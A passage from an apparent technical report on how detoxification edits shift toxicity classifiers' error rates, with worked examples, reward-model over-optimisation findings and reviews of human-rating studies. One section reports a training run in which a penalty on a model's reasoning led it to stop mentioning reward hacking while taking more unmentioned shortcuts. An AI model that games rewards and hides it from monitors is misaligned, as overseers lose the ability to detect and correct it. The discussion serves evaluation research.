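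### What a filter leaves behind

A filter is the easiest case to calculate. In the running example, 10% of the original model's outputs are toxic, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The developer does not change the model but regenerates every flagged output until it passes the classifier.

Of 10,000 first attempts, 1,000 are toxic and 200 of these pass. Of the 9,000 harmless attempts, 8,820 pass. The toxic share of the accepted outputs is therefore 200/9,020, or 2.2%. In general,

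toxic share after filtering = p(1 − Se) / [p(1 − Se) + (1 − p)Sp].

If the same classifier then scores the accepted outputs, the measured toxicity rate is 0% however many of them are toxic, because the classifier has already passed every one. Its sensitivity on this text is therefore 0 and its specificity is 1, so Youden's J is 0. In this example, the filter reduced harm by 78%, but the measured reduction is 100%.

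The figure of 2.2% assumes that every prompt is equally likely to draw a toxic output. If instead an eighth of the prompts draw one 80% of the time and the rest never do, the original toxic share is still 10%, but on those prompts the system often regenerates until it produces a toxic output that the classifier misses. The final share is then 5.6%. In the extreme case, a tenth of the prompts always draw toxic outputs, and regeneration leaves the toxic share at 10% even though the classifier flags none of the final outputs. If the system withholds flagged outputs without replacing them, 2.2% of the outputs it delivers are toxic in all three cases.

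A second classifier can detect some of what the filter missed. Let Se₁ be the filter's sensitivity on the original model's outputs, Se₂ the second classifier's, and joint detection the share of toxic outputs that both flag. The second classifier alone catches Se₂ minus the joint detection, and the filter misses 1 − Se₁. If every prompt is alike, or the system simply withholds flagged outputs, then

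second classifier's sensitivity on the remaining toxic outputs = (Se₂ − joint detection) / (1 − Se₁).

Suppose both classifiers have a sensitivity of 0.80. If they err independently, they jointly detect 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 of the toxic outputs, and the second classifier's sensitivity on those that the filter misses is still 0.16/0.20 = 0.80. If joint detection is 0.74, that sensitivity falls to 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. The edit and the evaluator then share errors, in the sense that the evaluator misses a larger share of the toxic outputs that the edit leaves in place than of toxic outputs overall. Joint detection can be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80 here, so a second classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 on the original outputs could catch everything that the filter missed or nothing at all.

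Classifiers can also share false alarms. Suppose two classifiers each flag 2% of harmless outputs, and half of the harmless outputs that one flags are also flagged by the other. Filtering with the first classifier removes the shared ones, so the second flags only 0.01/0.98, or 1.0%, of the harmless outputs that remain. The table shows what each evaluator would report after filtering. Each classifier flagged 9.8% of the original outputs.

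| Evaluator of the filtered outputs | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Reported toxic share | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter itself | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Second classifier, independent errors | 0.80 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 62% |
| Second classifier, shared misses | 0.30 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 73% |
| Second classifier, shared misses and false alarms | 0.30 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 83% |
| Perfect reference labels | 1 | 0% | 2.2% | 78% |

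A second classifier with independent errors understates the fall, as usually happens when error rates are equal in both arms. One that shares both kinds of error overstates it. The 73% in the middle row is closer to the true value than the 62% above it, but only because the lost sensitivity happens to offset some of the false alarms.

### From overt to implicit toxicity

A filter only selects among the outputs a model already produces, but an edit to the model can replace slurs with veiled insults. This can lower the classifier's overall sensitivity even though the classifier hasn't changed, as in the earlier examples.

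Suppose a classifier catches 95% of overt toxicity, such as slurs and obscene abuse, and 20% of implicit toxicity, such as insinuations and stereotypes in polite language. If 80% of the toxic outputs are overt, the overall sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80. It falls to 0.40 if only about 27% are overt. Two different edits can produce that mix. The counts are for 10,000 outputs, with a specificity of 0.98 throughout.

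| | Overt | Implicit | All toxic outputs | Toxic outputs flagged | Sensitivity | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 9.8% |
| Edit replaces overt with implicit toxicity | 267 | 733 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 | 5.8% |
| Edit removes overt toxicity and adds nothing | 73 | 200 | 273 | 109 | 0.40 | 3.0% |

The edit that replaces overt toxicity with implicit toxicity reproduces the false improvement from the previous section, in which the classifier's toxicity estimate falls by 41% but actual toxicity does not fall. The edit that removes overt toxicity without replacing it lowers the classifier's sensitivity just as much, but actual toxicity falls by 73% and the estimate falls by 69%. A drop in sensitivity therefore doesn't prove that an edit failed, because judging the edit also requires finding out how much toxicity remains.

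Physicians call this dependence on the mix of cases spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect. A diagnostic test's sensitivity can differ between two clinics because one sees more advanced disease, and its specificity can differ because the healthy patients differ. Standard examples are the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a cancer marker, and the urine dipstick test for infection. A study that compares very sick patients with very healthy ones can make a test look more accurate than it is in ordinary practice. Similarly, a classifier that separates flagrant abuse from encyclopedia prose may do much worse on the output of an edited model whose remaining toxicity is mild or indirect.

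The spectrum effect also explains why classifiers are likely to share errors. Two classifiers might each catch 95% of overt and 20% of implicit toxicity, and err independently of each other within each type. If one of them filters the outputs, it misses 40 of the 800 overt outputs and 160 of the 200 implicit ones. The remaining toxicity is 80% implicit, so the other classifier catches only 35% of it. In the notation above, their joint detection is 0.73. Two classifiers can therefore share errors without common training data or architecture, as long as both are less accurate on the same kinds of text.

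Singh and colleagues give an example in which something like substitution seems to occur. The prompt ends with "she's full". The original Mistral-7B completes the phrase with an obscenity, and the text scores 0.93. The edited model continues with "of it", then complains about experts who insist that the economy is recovering, and the text scores 0.0006. The obscenity is gone and the text is milder, but the accusation against the woman remains. A single example can't show how often this happens. *CausalDetox* acknowledges the general risk that its edit reduces explicit toxicity while subtler harm persists, and notes that automated classifiers can miss toxicity that depends on context.

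An edit can also raise the classifier's specificity by changing the harmless outputs. Toxicity datasets contain misleading associations between the toxic label and African-American English or mentions of minority groups, and detoxification methods can exploit them. *CausalDetox* notes that earlier methods may suppress benign language, particularly that of minorities. Suppose 5% of the harmless outputs contain such language, and the classifier wrongly flags 21% of these but only 1% of the others, for an overall false-positive rate of 2%. If an edit replaces that language with blander text, the rate falls to 1% and the measured toxic share drops from 9.8% to 8.9%, even though the model is no less toxic and has become less useful to some users.

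### Exploitation and changes of style

Error rates can shift because someone optimised against the classifier, or because the edit changed the model's style for other reasons. In the first case, a training procedure or a researcher keeps whatever changes lower the score. Some of these changes reduce toxicity, but others lower the score only by making toxicity harder to detect. In the second case, developers might fine-tune a model on courteous human-written replies without using the classifier at all. If the model becomes more polite but no less contemptuous, the classifier can still miss more of its toxic outputs.

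Neither process requires the model or its developers to intend any deception. The same algebra corrects the measured effect whichever process is responsible, but the cause matters when choosing another evaluator. A classifier that makes different errors can reveal that an edit exploited the errors of the classifier that guided it. If the edited model has instead adopted a style that most classifiers misread, changing classifiers may help little.

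Exploitation should also grow with the amount of optimisation. Researchers have studied this most closely with reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer and which developers use to train language models. When a reward model only approximates what people want, training a language model to score ever higher on it eventually makes the answers worse. This is called over-optimisation, and it is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

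Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, then optimised a language model against each proxy. One method was reinforcement learning and another was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score kept improving. For best-of-n they found

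gain in gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. By this formula the true gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

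Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the proxy and gold scores mainly to two effects. First, if a proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, choosing the highest scores partly selects for noise that happens to raise the score. When the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the gain in the proxy's score is real, but the true score still rises. Similarly, the filter reduces harm by less than the classifier's scores indicate. The second effect occurs when optimisation pushes the model towards text unlike the proxy's training data, where the features that the proxy relies on no longer indicate quality. The researchers expect this effect to cause most of the eventual decline in the gold score, and it is closer to the replacement of overt with implicit toxicity. They distinguish both effects from the language model actively manipulating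 the proxy, which they thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to attempt.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ across possible answers, and the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

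Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of pairwise comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, letting the model move further from the original increases the risk of over-optimisation without raising this limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could support. With noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well, while curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. Multiplying the data by 500 raises √(log M) by only about 40%, so collecting more labels gives limited protection.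 Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of human judges. They also selected or reweighted existing answers rather than retraining the language model.

Developers often limit KL divergence to prevent over-optimisation, but such a limit does not keep the evaluator accurate. The filter in the running example accepts 90.2% of outputs. If all prompts are alike, the filtered model's KL divergence from the original model is −log 0.902, or about 0.10, compared with about 10 for best-of-60,000 sampling. Yet this small shift reduces the filtering classifier's sensitivity from 0.80 to zero. Gao and colleagues warn that very small but well-targeted changes could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

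### A penalty on what a model writes

A recent case at Google shows error rates changing during training, although it concerns cheating on tasks and not toxicity. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high reward without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. This gave the model an incentive to stop mentioning reward hacking, whether or not it stopped doing it.

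According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while the features of solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

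Given these figures, a monitor that detected every shortcut mentioned in the model's reasoning would have had a sensitivity of 0.89 at the start of training and 0.64 at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the associated features did, the number detected would have fallen by about 10%, and the behaviour would have appeared to improve while it was getting worse.

In a comparable run, the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the change in the affected run, which was small and did not contribute to any production model. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

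## What do human ratings of detoxified models show?

People have to read a model's outputs to find out whether an edit has changed a classifier's error rates. The human ratings published so far mostly confirm that detoxified models are less toxic. Where the ratings disagree with the classifier, it is usually because the classifier flagged harmless text as toxic, which tends to make the improvement look smaller than it is. There is much less evidence about toxic outputs that the classifier misses, because raters have read few of the low-scoring outputs, which make up nearly all of what an edited model produces.

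### Three interventions and 49 raters

The most detailed study is still an early one. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, took a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and tried three interventions, alone and in combination:

- They scored C4, a collection of 365 million web documents, with Perspective, removed the documents above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, kept 22% of the documents.
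- They filtered outputs with a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT. The system generated up to four continuations of a prompt and stopped at the first that scored below 0.01. If none did, it returned the lowest-scoring one.
- They steered the model with Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), a method that uses a small classifier to push the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes.

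Perspective also scored the outputs, so Welbl and colleagues filtered them with BERT to avoid using one classifier for both tasks. The separation was incomplete, because Perspective had been used to select the training text and BERT had been trained on comments that Jigsaw released.

The table gives the share of prompts for which Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5. The last column covers text the models wrote without a prompt.

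| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| Best earlier result (GPT-2 with PPLM) | 49% | 17% | 5% |

The combination improved on the best earlier result 6-fold for toxic prompts and 17-fold for non-toxic ones. Because the scores were so close to zero, Welbl and colleagues doubted that further reductions would be meaningful, so they used human raters.

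The researchers selected 300 continuations for each model. At least three people from a pool of 49 read each one with its prompt and judged whether the continuation added toxicity, using labels and instructions adapted from Perspective's. They dropped the "not sure" answers, about 1% of all answers, and averaged the rest. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for the original model's outputs, so these reference labels are uncertain.

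High-scoring outputs had become so rare that a random sample would have contained hardly any, so the researchers sorted outputs into four bands by the Perspective score of the prompt and continuation together. They drew 35% of the sample from each of the two bands below 0.5 and 15% from each of the two above, limiting the high-scoring share to 30% to protect the raters. They then weighted the ratings to correct for the oversampling. Even so, 62% of the raters reported at some point that the task affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text.

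Human-rated toxicity fell too, and across the models it largely tracked the average Perspective score. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened with stronger interventions. After the strongest interventions, most of the outputs that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false positives.

Some of Perspective's false alarms are odd, such as a toxicity score of 0.90 for a description of a Belgian-style ale and 0.95 for an advertisement for a music course. Five of the seven examples in Welbl and colleagues' paper contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur, and Perspective may have reacted to that fragment. The BERT filter had accepted these texts, or at least scored them lowest of four attempts, so the two classifiers do not share every false alarm.

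### Why most flagged outputs can be false alarms

It is tempting to conclude that the interventions made Perspective less accurate. But positive predictive value (PPV), as noted earlier, falls as toxicity becomes rarer even if the classifier's error rates stay the same:

PPV = Se·p / [Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)].

The table applies this formula to the running example's classifier, which has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The counts are for 10,000 outputs.

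| Truly toxic | Toxic outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | PPV | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 180 | 82% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 400 | 190 | 68% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 29% | 2.8% |

Once the toxic share drops below 2.4%, most of the outputs this classifier flags are false alarms. A successful edit can therefore produce the pattern that Welbl and colleagues found even if the classifier's error rates are the same in each arm. To show that specificity had changed, they would have needed to compare the share of harmless outputs that Perspective flagged in each arm.

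False alarms among the flagged outputs also suggest that the classifier understates the benefit, which is the opposite of the usual worry about detoxification. In the table, toxicity falls by 90% from the first row to the last, but the measured share falls by only 72%. Because the measured share equals Se·p/PPV, the relationship holds for any error rates:

measured ratio = true ratio × (Se, edited / Se, original) × (PPV, original / PPV, edited).

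If sensitivity stays the same, a drop in PPV from 82% to 29% makes the measured ratio of toxicity after the edit to toxicity before it 2.8 times too large, so the edit looks less effective than it was. The classifier would exaggerate the benefit only if its sensitivity fell by more than about 65%. We can't rule this out from PPV alone, because calculating sensitivity also requires the number of toxic outputs the classifier missed.

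The same caution applies to the study's best-known figure. Of the original model's outputs that Perspective flagged (scored above 0.5), 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% for the model with the strictest training filter. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. An 86% fall in the total number of flagged outputs would produce the whole increase for "gay" even if the number containing the word stayed the same. If prompts of the same type are treated as alike, the automatic scores suggest that the total fell by between 68% and 91%, depending on the type of prompt and the length of the text. The number of flagged outputs containing "gay" may therefore have dropped by a third or more than doubled. Most of the increase in the word's share comes from the drop in other flagged text.

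One of the researchers inspected 50 of these outputs at random and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

Welbl and colleagues also report the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between each classifier's scores and the human ratings. The classifier that guided an edit did not consistently lose accuracy on the result. After the strictest training filter, which used Perspective to choose the text, Perspective's correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.30, while BERT's fell only from 0.59 to 0.54, possibly because the edit removed the toxicity that Perspective detects and left the rest. After the output filter, which used BERT, Perspective's correlation fell to 0.35, while BERT's was 0.62. Correlation also depends on how much toxicity varies within a sample, so it is a poor substitute for error rates.

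### Comparing outputs side by side

Raters can also judge an edit without reference to any classifier's score. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) tested AURA, a method that reduces the activity of individual neurons according to how well each one distinguishes toxic sentences from non-toxic ones. Both those sentences and the training data of the classifier that scored the results came from Jigsaw's data. The researchers had chosen that classifier because, of the seven they tried, it agreed best with Perspective. The edited models and the classifier may therefore have shared errors.

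The human evaluation covered seven models, each given 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts chosen at random. Five people from a pool of 108 compared the original and edited continuations of each prompt and decided which was less toxic, if either. The percentages below show the raters' verdicts next to the fall in the classifier's toxicity score, which was measured on a larger set of prompts.

| Model | Fall in classifier score | Edited less toxic | Original less toxic | Equal |
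|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 37% | 12% | 51% |
| Falcon-7B | 53% | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| MPT-7B | 44% | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42% | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| MPT-30B | 39% | 31% | 13% | 56% |
| Falcon-40B | 38% | 34% | 15% | 51% |
| GPT2-XL | 24% | 28% | 23% | 49% |

On average, raters found the edited continuation less toxic in 35% of cases and the original less toxic in 14%. Across the seven models, the edits that lowered the classifier's score most also tended to do best with raters, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the fall in score and the raters' net preference. This is good evidence that the classifier ranked the edits roughly correctly.

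The human evidence for GPT2-XL is weaker than its reported significance suggests. Suau and colleagues mark all seven results as statistically significant, but they tested the verdicts against an equal three-way split. The large number of ties is enough to make the result significant even if raters have no preference between the models. Excluding ties, the verdicts split 28 to 23, which is well within chance. For the other six models, raters clearly preferred the edited version.

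Preferences alone cannot show that the edited continuations are about half as toxic, as the study describes them. If each preference means that one continuation was toxic and the other was not, the edit lowered the toxic share by 35 − 14 = 21 percentage points. The relative reduction depends on the ties. It is 60% (from 35% to 14%) if both continuations were harmless in every tie, and 24% (from 86% to 65%) if both were toxic. Raters may also have preferred the milder of two toxic texts, which would make even the 21 points uncertain. Calculating the classifier's sensitivity and specificity would require a separate label for each continuation.

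Raters also found the edited continuation less coherent with its prompt in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%.

In *CausalDetox*, two of the researchers rated LLaMA-3-8B's outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which version of the model had written each one. The average toxicity rating was 0.240 for the original model, 0.184 after the paper's edit (a 23.3% reduction) and 0.203 after a rival method that chooses attention heads by how accurately they predict toxicity (a 15.4% reduction). The Detoxify classifier's scores for the same model, averaged over the three datasets the prompts came from, fell by 26% and 20%, so the raters and the classifier agree closely on the size of the effect.

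With only 60 outputs, this agreement could be due to chance. The difference between 0.240 and 0.184 corresponds to three or four outputs, and the difference between the two methods to about one. The raters disagreed on 13% of the outputs, or about eight. If two people had rated every output, each average would be a multiple of 1/120. None of the three is, so some ratings must be missing or weighted. The result is weak evidence that the edit reduced toxicity and almost no evidence that it worked better than the other method.

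### Dialect and identity terms

If a classifier raises more false alarms on one dialect, its scores can show a difference in toxicity that does not exist. Welbl and colleagues tested for this by prompting the original model and the one trained on the most strictly filtered data with tweets in African-American English and in White-aligned English. For the original model, Perspective flagged at least one of 25 continuations for 72% of the African-American English prompts and 59% of the White-aligned English prompts. For the filtered model, the figures were 22% and 14%. Human raters did not see this gap between dialects. Their average toxicity ratings, from 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

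| | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Strictest training filter | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

Welbl and colleagues take this as a sign of the limits of automatic evaluation, but there are too few ratings to show whether they are right. Perspective's 13-point gap is in the share of prompts with at least one flagged continuation. If all prompts in a dialect were equally likely to produce a flagged continuation, the flagged shares of single continuations would be 5.0% and 3.5%, a gap of 1.5 points. The standard error of the gap between the two human averages is about 4.5 points, so the raters could easily have missed a real 1.5-point difference. The reduction within each dialect is also less than two standard errors from zero.

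There is better evidence that detoxification changes how models handle the language of minority groups. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2: fine-tuning on non-toxic text; PPLM; GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model; and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten outputs. They then measured each model's perplexity on tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and GeDi at its strongest raised that ratio to almost 400.

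The researchers used Perspective to decide which tweets were non-toxic. If Perspective wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English, the test excluded those tweets, and the edited models might have done worst on them.

Crowdworkers then compared continuations from each edited model with GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect and three raters for each comparison. They rated the continuations from all four methods less toxic than GPT-2's. They also found that quality suffered more when the prompt was in African-American English, especially in staying on topic. On that measure, they preferred GeDi's output half as often for African-American English prompts as for White-aligned ones.

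Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used by all four methods. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with African-American English had marked harmless comments in the dialect as toxic, and many truly toxic comments mention minorities in order to attack them. Detoxifying a model with this data therefore steers it away from the dialect and from mentions of minorities, as well as from abuse.

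Avoiding harmless text of this kind can raise the classifier's specificity and so exaggerate the fall in toxicity (see the previous section). Xu and colleagues did not measure error rates, so the size of this effect is unknown. The remaining false alarms have the opposite effect and make the improvement look smaller.

### Toxic outputs that the classifier misses

An edit may leave behind or create toxicity that the classifier cannot detect. To test this, raters have to read outputs with low scores. In Welbl and colleagues' study, about 210 of the 300 continuations for each model came from the two score bands below 0.5. But only about 105 of those came from the band below 0.25, which contains nearly all of the model's outputs after a strong intervention.

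Suppose the raters found none of these 105 toxic. The toxic share of the whole band could still be as high as 2.8%, by the usual 95% limit. Suppose also that Perspective flags 0.5% of the outputs and that half of these are truly toxic. It then catches toxic text in 0.25% of all outputs and misses it in anywhere from 0 to about 2.8%, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1. No reweighting can recover this information from so few ratings, though how to sample low-scoring outputs more efficiently is a question of audit design.

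Within the lowest band, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the human ratings for the strictly filtered model than for the original (0.59 against 0.32 for toxic prompts, and 0.38 against 0.28 for non-toxic ones). Perspective therefore ranked low-scoring text no worse after the edit, although a classifier that ranks text well can still miss many toxic outputs if the threshold is too high.

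The side-by-side ratings of AURA are also relevant, because the researchers did not select the pairs by score. Raters preferred the edited text by 35% to 14%, a margin that should have been much smaller if the edited models had merely replaced open abuse with insinuation and the raters had noticed. However, the raters' instructions were close to Perspective's definition of toxicity, so the raters may have missed some of the same polite hostility that a classifier misses.

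Such misses are plausible for misogyny. *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023) fine-tuned two language models on posts from two "incel" (involuntarily celibate) communities on Reddit that differ mainly in how misogynistic they are. An open-source toxicity classifier could not meaningfully distinguish the two models' outputs, but a list of misogynistic terms could. An edit that made a model more misogynistic, but no ruder in other ways, might therefore leave its toxicity score unchanged. However, the study does not provide an estimate of the classifier's sensitivity, because nobody rated the outputs and it inferred which model should be more misogynistic from earlier research on the two communities.

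*Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) adds human labels, but for tweets written by people rather than by models. Perspective's average score was 0.572 for explicit misogyny and 0.493 for implicit misogyny. With a threshold of 0.5, an implicit tweet with the average score would not be flagged. But the averages differ by only 0.08, which doesn't support a gap as large as the one between the 95% and 20% detection rates in the previous section's invented example. The number of tweets of each kind that fall below the threshold depends on how widely the scores are spread.

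Dong and colleagues come closest to a full test. People labelled all of Qwen2-7B's answers before and after a knowledge edit, including those that the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had classified as safe. Of 100 English answers, the judge classified 84 as unsafe before the edit and 7 after it, while people classified 88 and 3 as unsafe. The judge and the human labels agreed on 96% of the answers both times. The four disagreements each time equal the difference between the two unsafe totals, so within each set of answers the judge must have erred in only one direction relative to the human labels. This is enough to reconstruct the full table of judge labels against human labels.

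| | Original: unsafe | Original: safe | Edited: unsafe | Edited: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 84 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge did not flag | 4 | 12 | 0 | 93 |

The judge missed four unsafe answers before the edit and none after it. Its PPV dropped from 100% to 43%, as expected when unsafe answers become rare. It understated the improvement, since unsafe answers fell by 85 percentage points according to people and by 77 according to the judge. Its specificity was 12 out of 12 before the edit and 93 out of 97 after it, which is compatible with no change.

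This case is easier than most because the answers responded to requests such as how to hack a cash machine, where harm is usually obvious. The method also edits the model for one attack at a time, and Dong and colleagues found that it worked less well when they targeted several kinds of unsafe behaviour together.

Only three unsafe answers remained after the edit, too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity precisely, and it could be as low as 0.37. This matters little here because people read all 93 unflagged answers and found none unsafe, so at most about 3% of such answers are unsafe. Even at that limit, the edit would have reduced unsafe answers from 88% to about 6%. For an edit that lowered toxicity from 2% to 1%, the same uncertainty of about three percentage points would be three times as large as the effect.

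## Can error rates measured on the original model be reused for the edited one?

Suppose people label a sample of the original model's outputs and find that the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. Using these figures to correct the classifier's score for the edited model works if the edit left both unchanged. If the edit changed either one, the correction often makes the score less accurate.

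### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It takes the formula for the measured share, Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p), and solves it for the true share p:

corrected share = (measured share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J. For the original model in the running example, the correction turns the classifier's 9.8% into the true 10%.

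In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction for language models that act as judges. They prefer it to rival methods because it still works when the outcome is more common in the labelled data than in the data being evaluated, or less common. In a simulation, they held a judge's error rates fixed, set the true share of correct answers at 50% in the data being evaluated, and varied that share from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. Of the corrections they tested, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. It therefore looks well suited to detoxification, where a successful edit makes toxicity rarer.

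Reuse also saves labour. People label one set of outputs, and every later model needs only a run of the classifier. Comparisons bring a further saving, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives. If an analyst applies the same sensitivity and specificity to both arms, most of the formula cancels:

corrected difference = measured difference / J.

Suppose people have labelled 100 toxic and 400 harmless outputs from the original model in the running example, and an edit then halves toxicity without changing the error rates. With 10,000 independent outputs from each model, the corrected estimate of the fall in toxicity is 5.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 points on either side. The 500 labels, all from the original model, seem to be enough to correct the estimate, and they would work for the next edit too.

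### The assumption behind reuse

Lee and colleagues' condition for reuse is that, for a given true label, the probability of each verdict from the judge must be the same in the labelled data and the new data. For toxicity, this means the classifier must be as likely to flag a toxic output from the edited model as one from the original model, and the same must hold for non-toxic outputs.

Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that analysts normally use the same judge and instructions on both datasets. But a fixed classifier is not enough to make it hold, as the earlier example of slurs and veiled insults showed. Lee and colleagues also warn that response length, response style or prompt type may affect a judge differently in the two datasets.

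Detoxification deliberately changes the style of a model's outputs, and it can also change their length. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation omitted. If an edited model puts several courteous sentences before an insult, the insult may fall past that limit. The classifier's sensitivity then drops even though the insult is the same.

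### What reuse does to an existing error

In the running example, one edited model is exactly as toxic as the original, but the classifier's sensitivity on its outputs is only 0.40, so it flags 5.8% of them as toxic. Correcting that figure with the original model's error rates gives (0.058 − 0.02)/0.78 = 4.9%, but the true rate is 10%. The correction therefore increases the spurious drop in toxicity from 4.0 points to 5.1.

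The reason follows from Schultzberg's formula, in which the measured change is J₀ (Youden's J on the original model's outputs) times the true change, plus a distortion from the shifts in the error rates. Reusing the original error rates divides everything by J₀:

corrected change = true change + distortion / J₀.

Dividing by 0.78 restores the true change to its full size, but it also magnifies the distortion. Here sensitivity drops by 0.40 on the 10% of outputs that are toxic, which gives a distortion of −4.0 points, and the division enlarges it to −4.0/0.78 = −5.1 points. Using the edited model's own sensitivity would have given the correct rate, (0.058 − 0.02)/0.38 = 10%.

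The table applies the original model's error rates to edited models from the earlier examples.

| Edited model | True toxic share | Measured share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as toxic, same error rates | 5.0% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| No less toxic, sensitivity halved | 10.0% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Overt toxicity removed, implicit toxicity left | 2.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Half as toxic, more false alarms | 5.0% | 10.7% | 11.1% |
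| Outputs filtered by the same classifier | 2.2% | 0.0% | −2.6% |

The correction works only for the model whose error rates stayed the same. For the model that lost its overt toxicity, the classifier's estimate of 3.0% was nearly right because false alarms offset missed insults. The correction removes the false alarms but still assumes that the classifier catches 80% of toxic outputs, so it halves the estimate.

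The filtered model's corrected share is negative, which is impossible. A classifier with a specificity of 0.98 must flag at least about 2% of any large set of outputs, so a measured share well below that means specificity has changed. The corrected share can also look plausible when the error rates have changed, as with the 4.9%.

Reusing the original error rates can still improve the estimate. If the distortion is in the opposite direction to the true change, dividing by J₀ brings the estimate closer to the truth, unless the distortion is so large that the measured change has the wrong sign. If the distortion exaggerates the change, reuse makes the estimate worse once the distortion exceeds J₀(1 − J₀)/(1 + J₀) times the true change, which is about a tenth of the true change when J₀ is 0.78. If the edit had no effect, reuse magnifies any distortion. An edit that exploits a classifier's blind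 spots makes the improvement look larger than it is, so reuse is most harmful in the case that worries developers most.

Reusing the original model's error rates would have helped in Dong and colleagues' knowledge edit. On the original model's answers, their judge had a sensitivity of 0.955 and raised no false alarms. Dividing the measured fall of 77 percentage points by 0.955 gives 81, closer to the 85 that people found. The distortion came from false alarms after the edit, which made a very large true fall look smaller.

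Reuse is less reliable in practice when the original model gives few safe answers. In the same data, it gave only 12, compared with 97 from the edited model, so the classifier's specificity of 1 on the original model was estimated from very few answers. Developers often test edits on prompts chosen to make the original model misbehave, which leaves few harmless outputs for estimating specificity, even though specificity matters most for the edited model.

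### Confident estimates with the wrong sign

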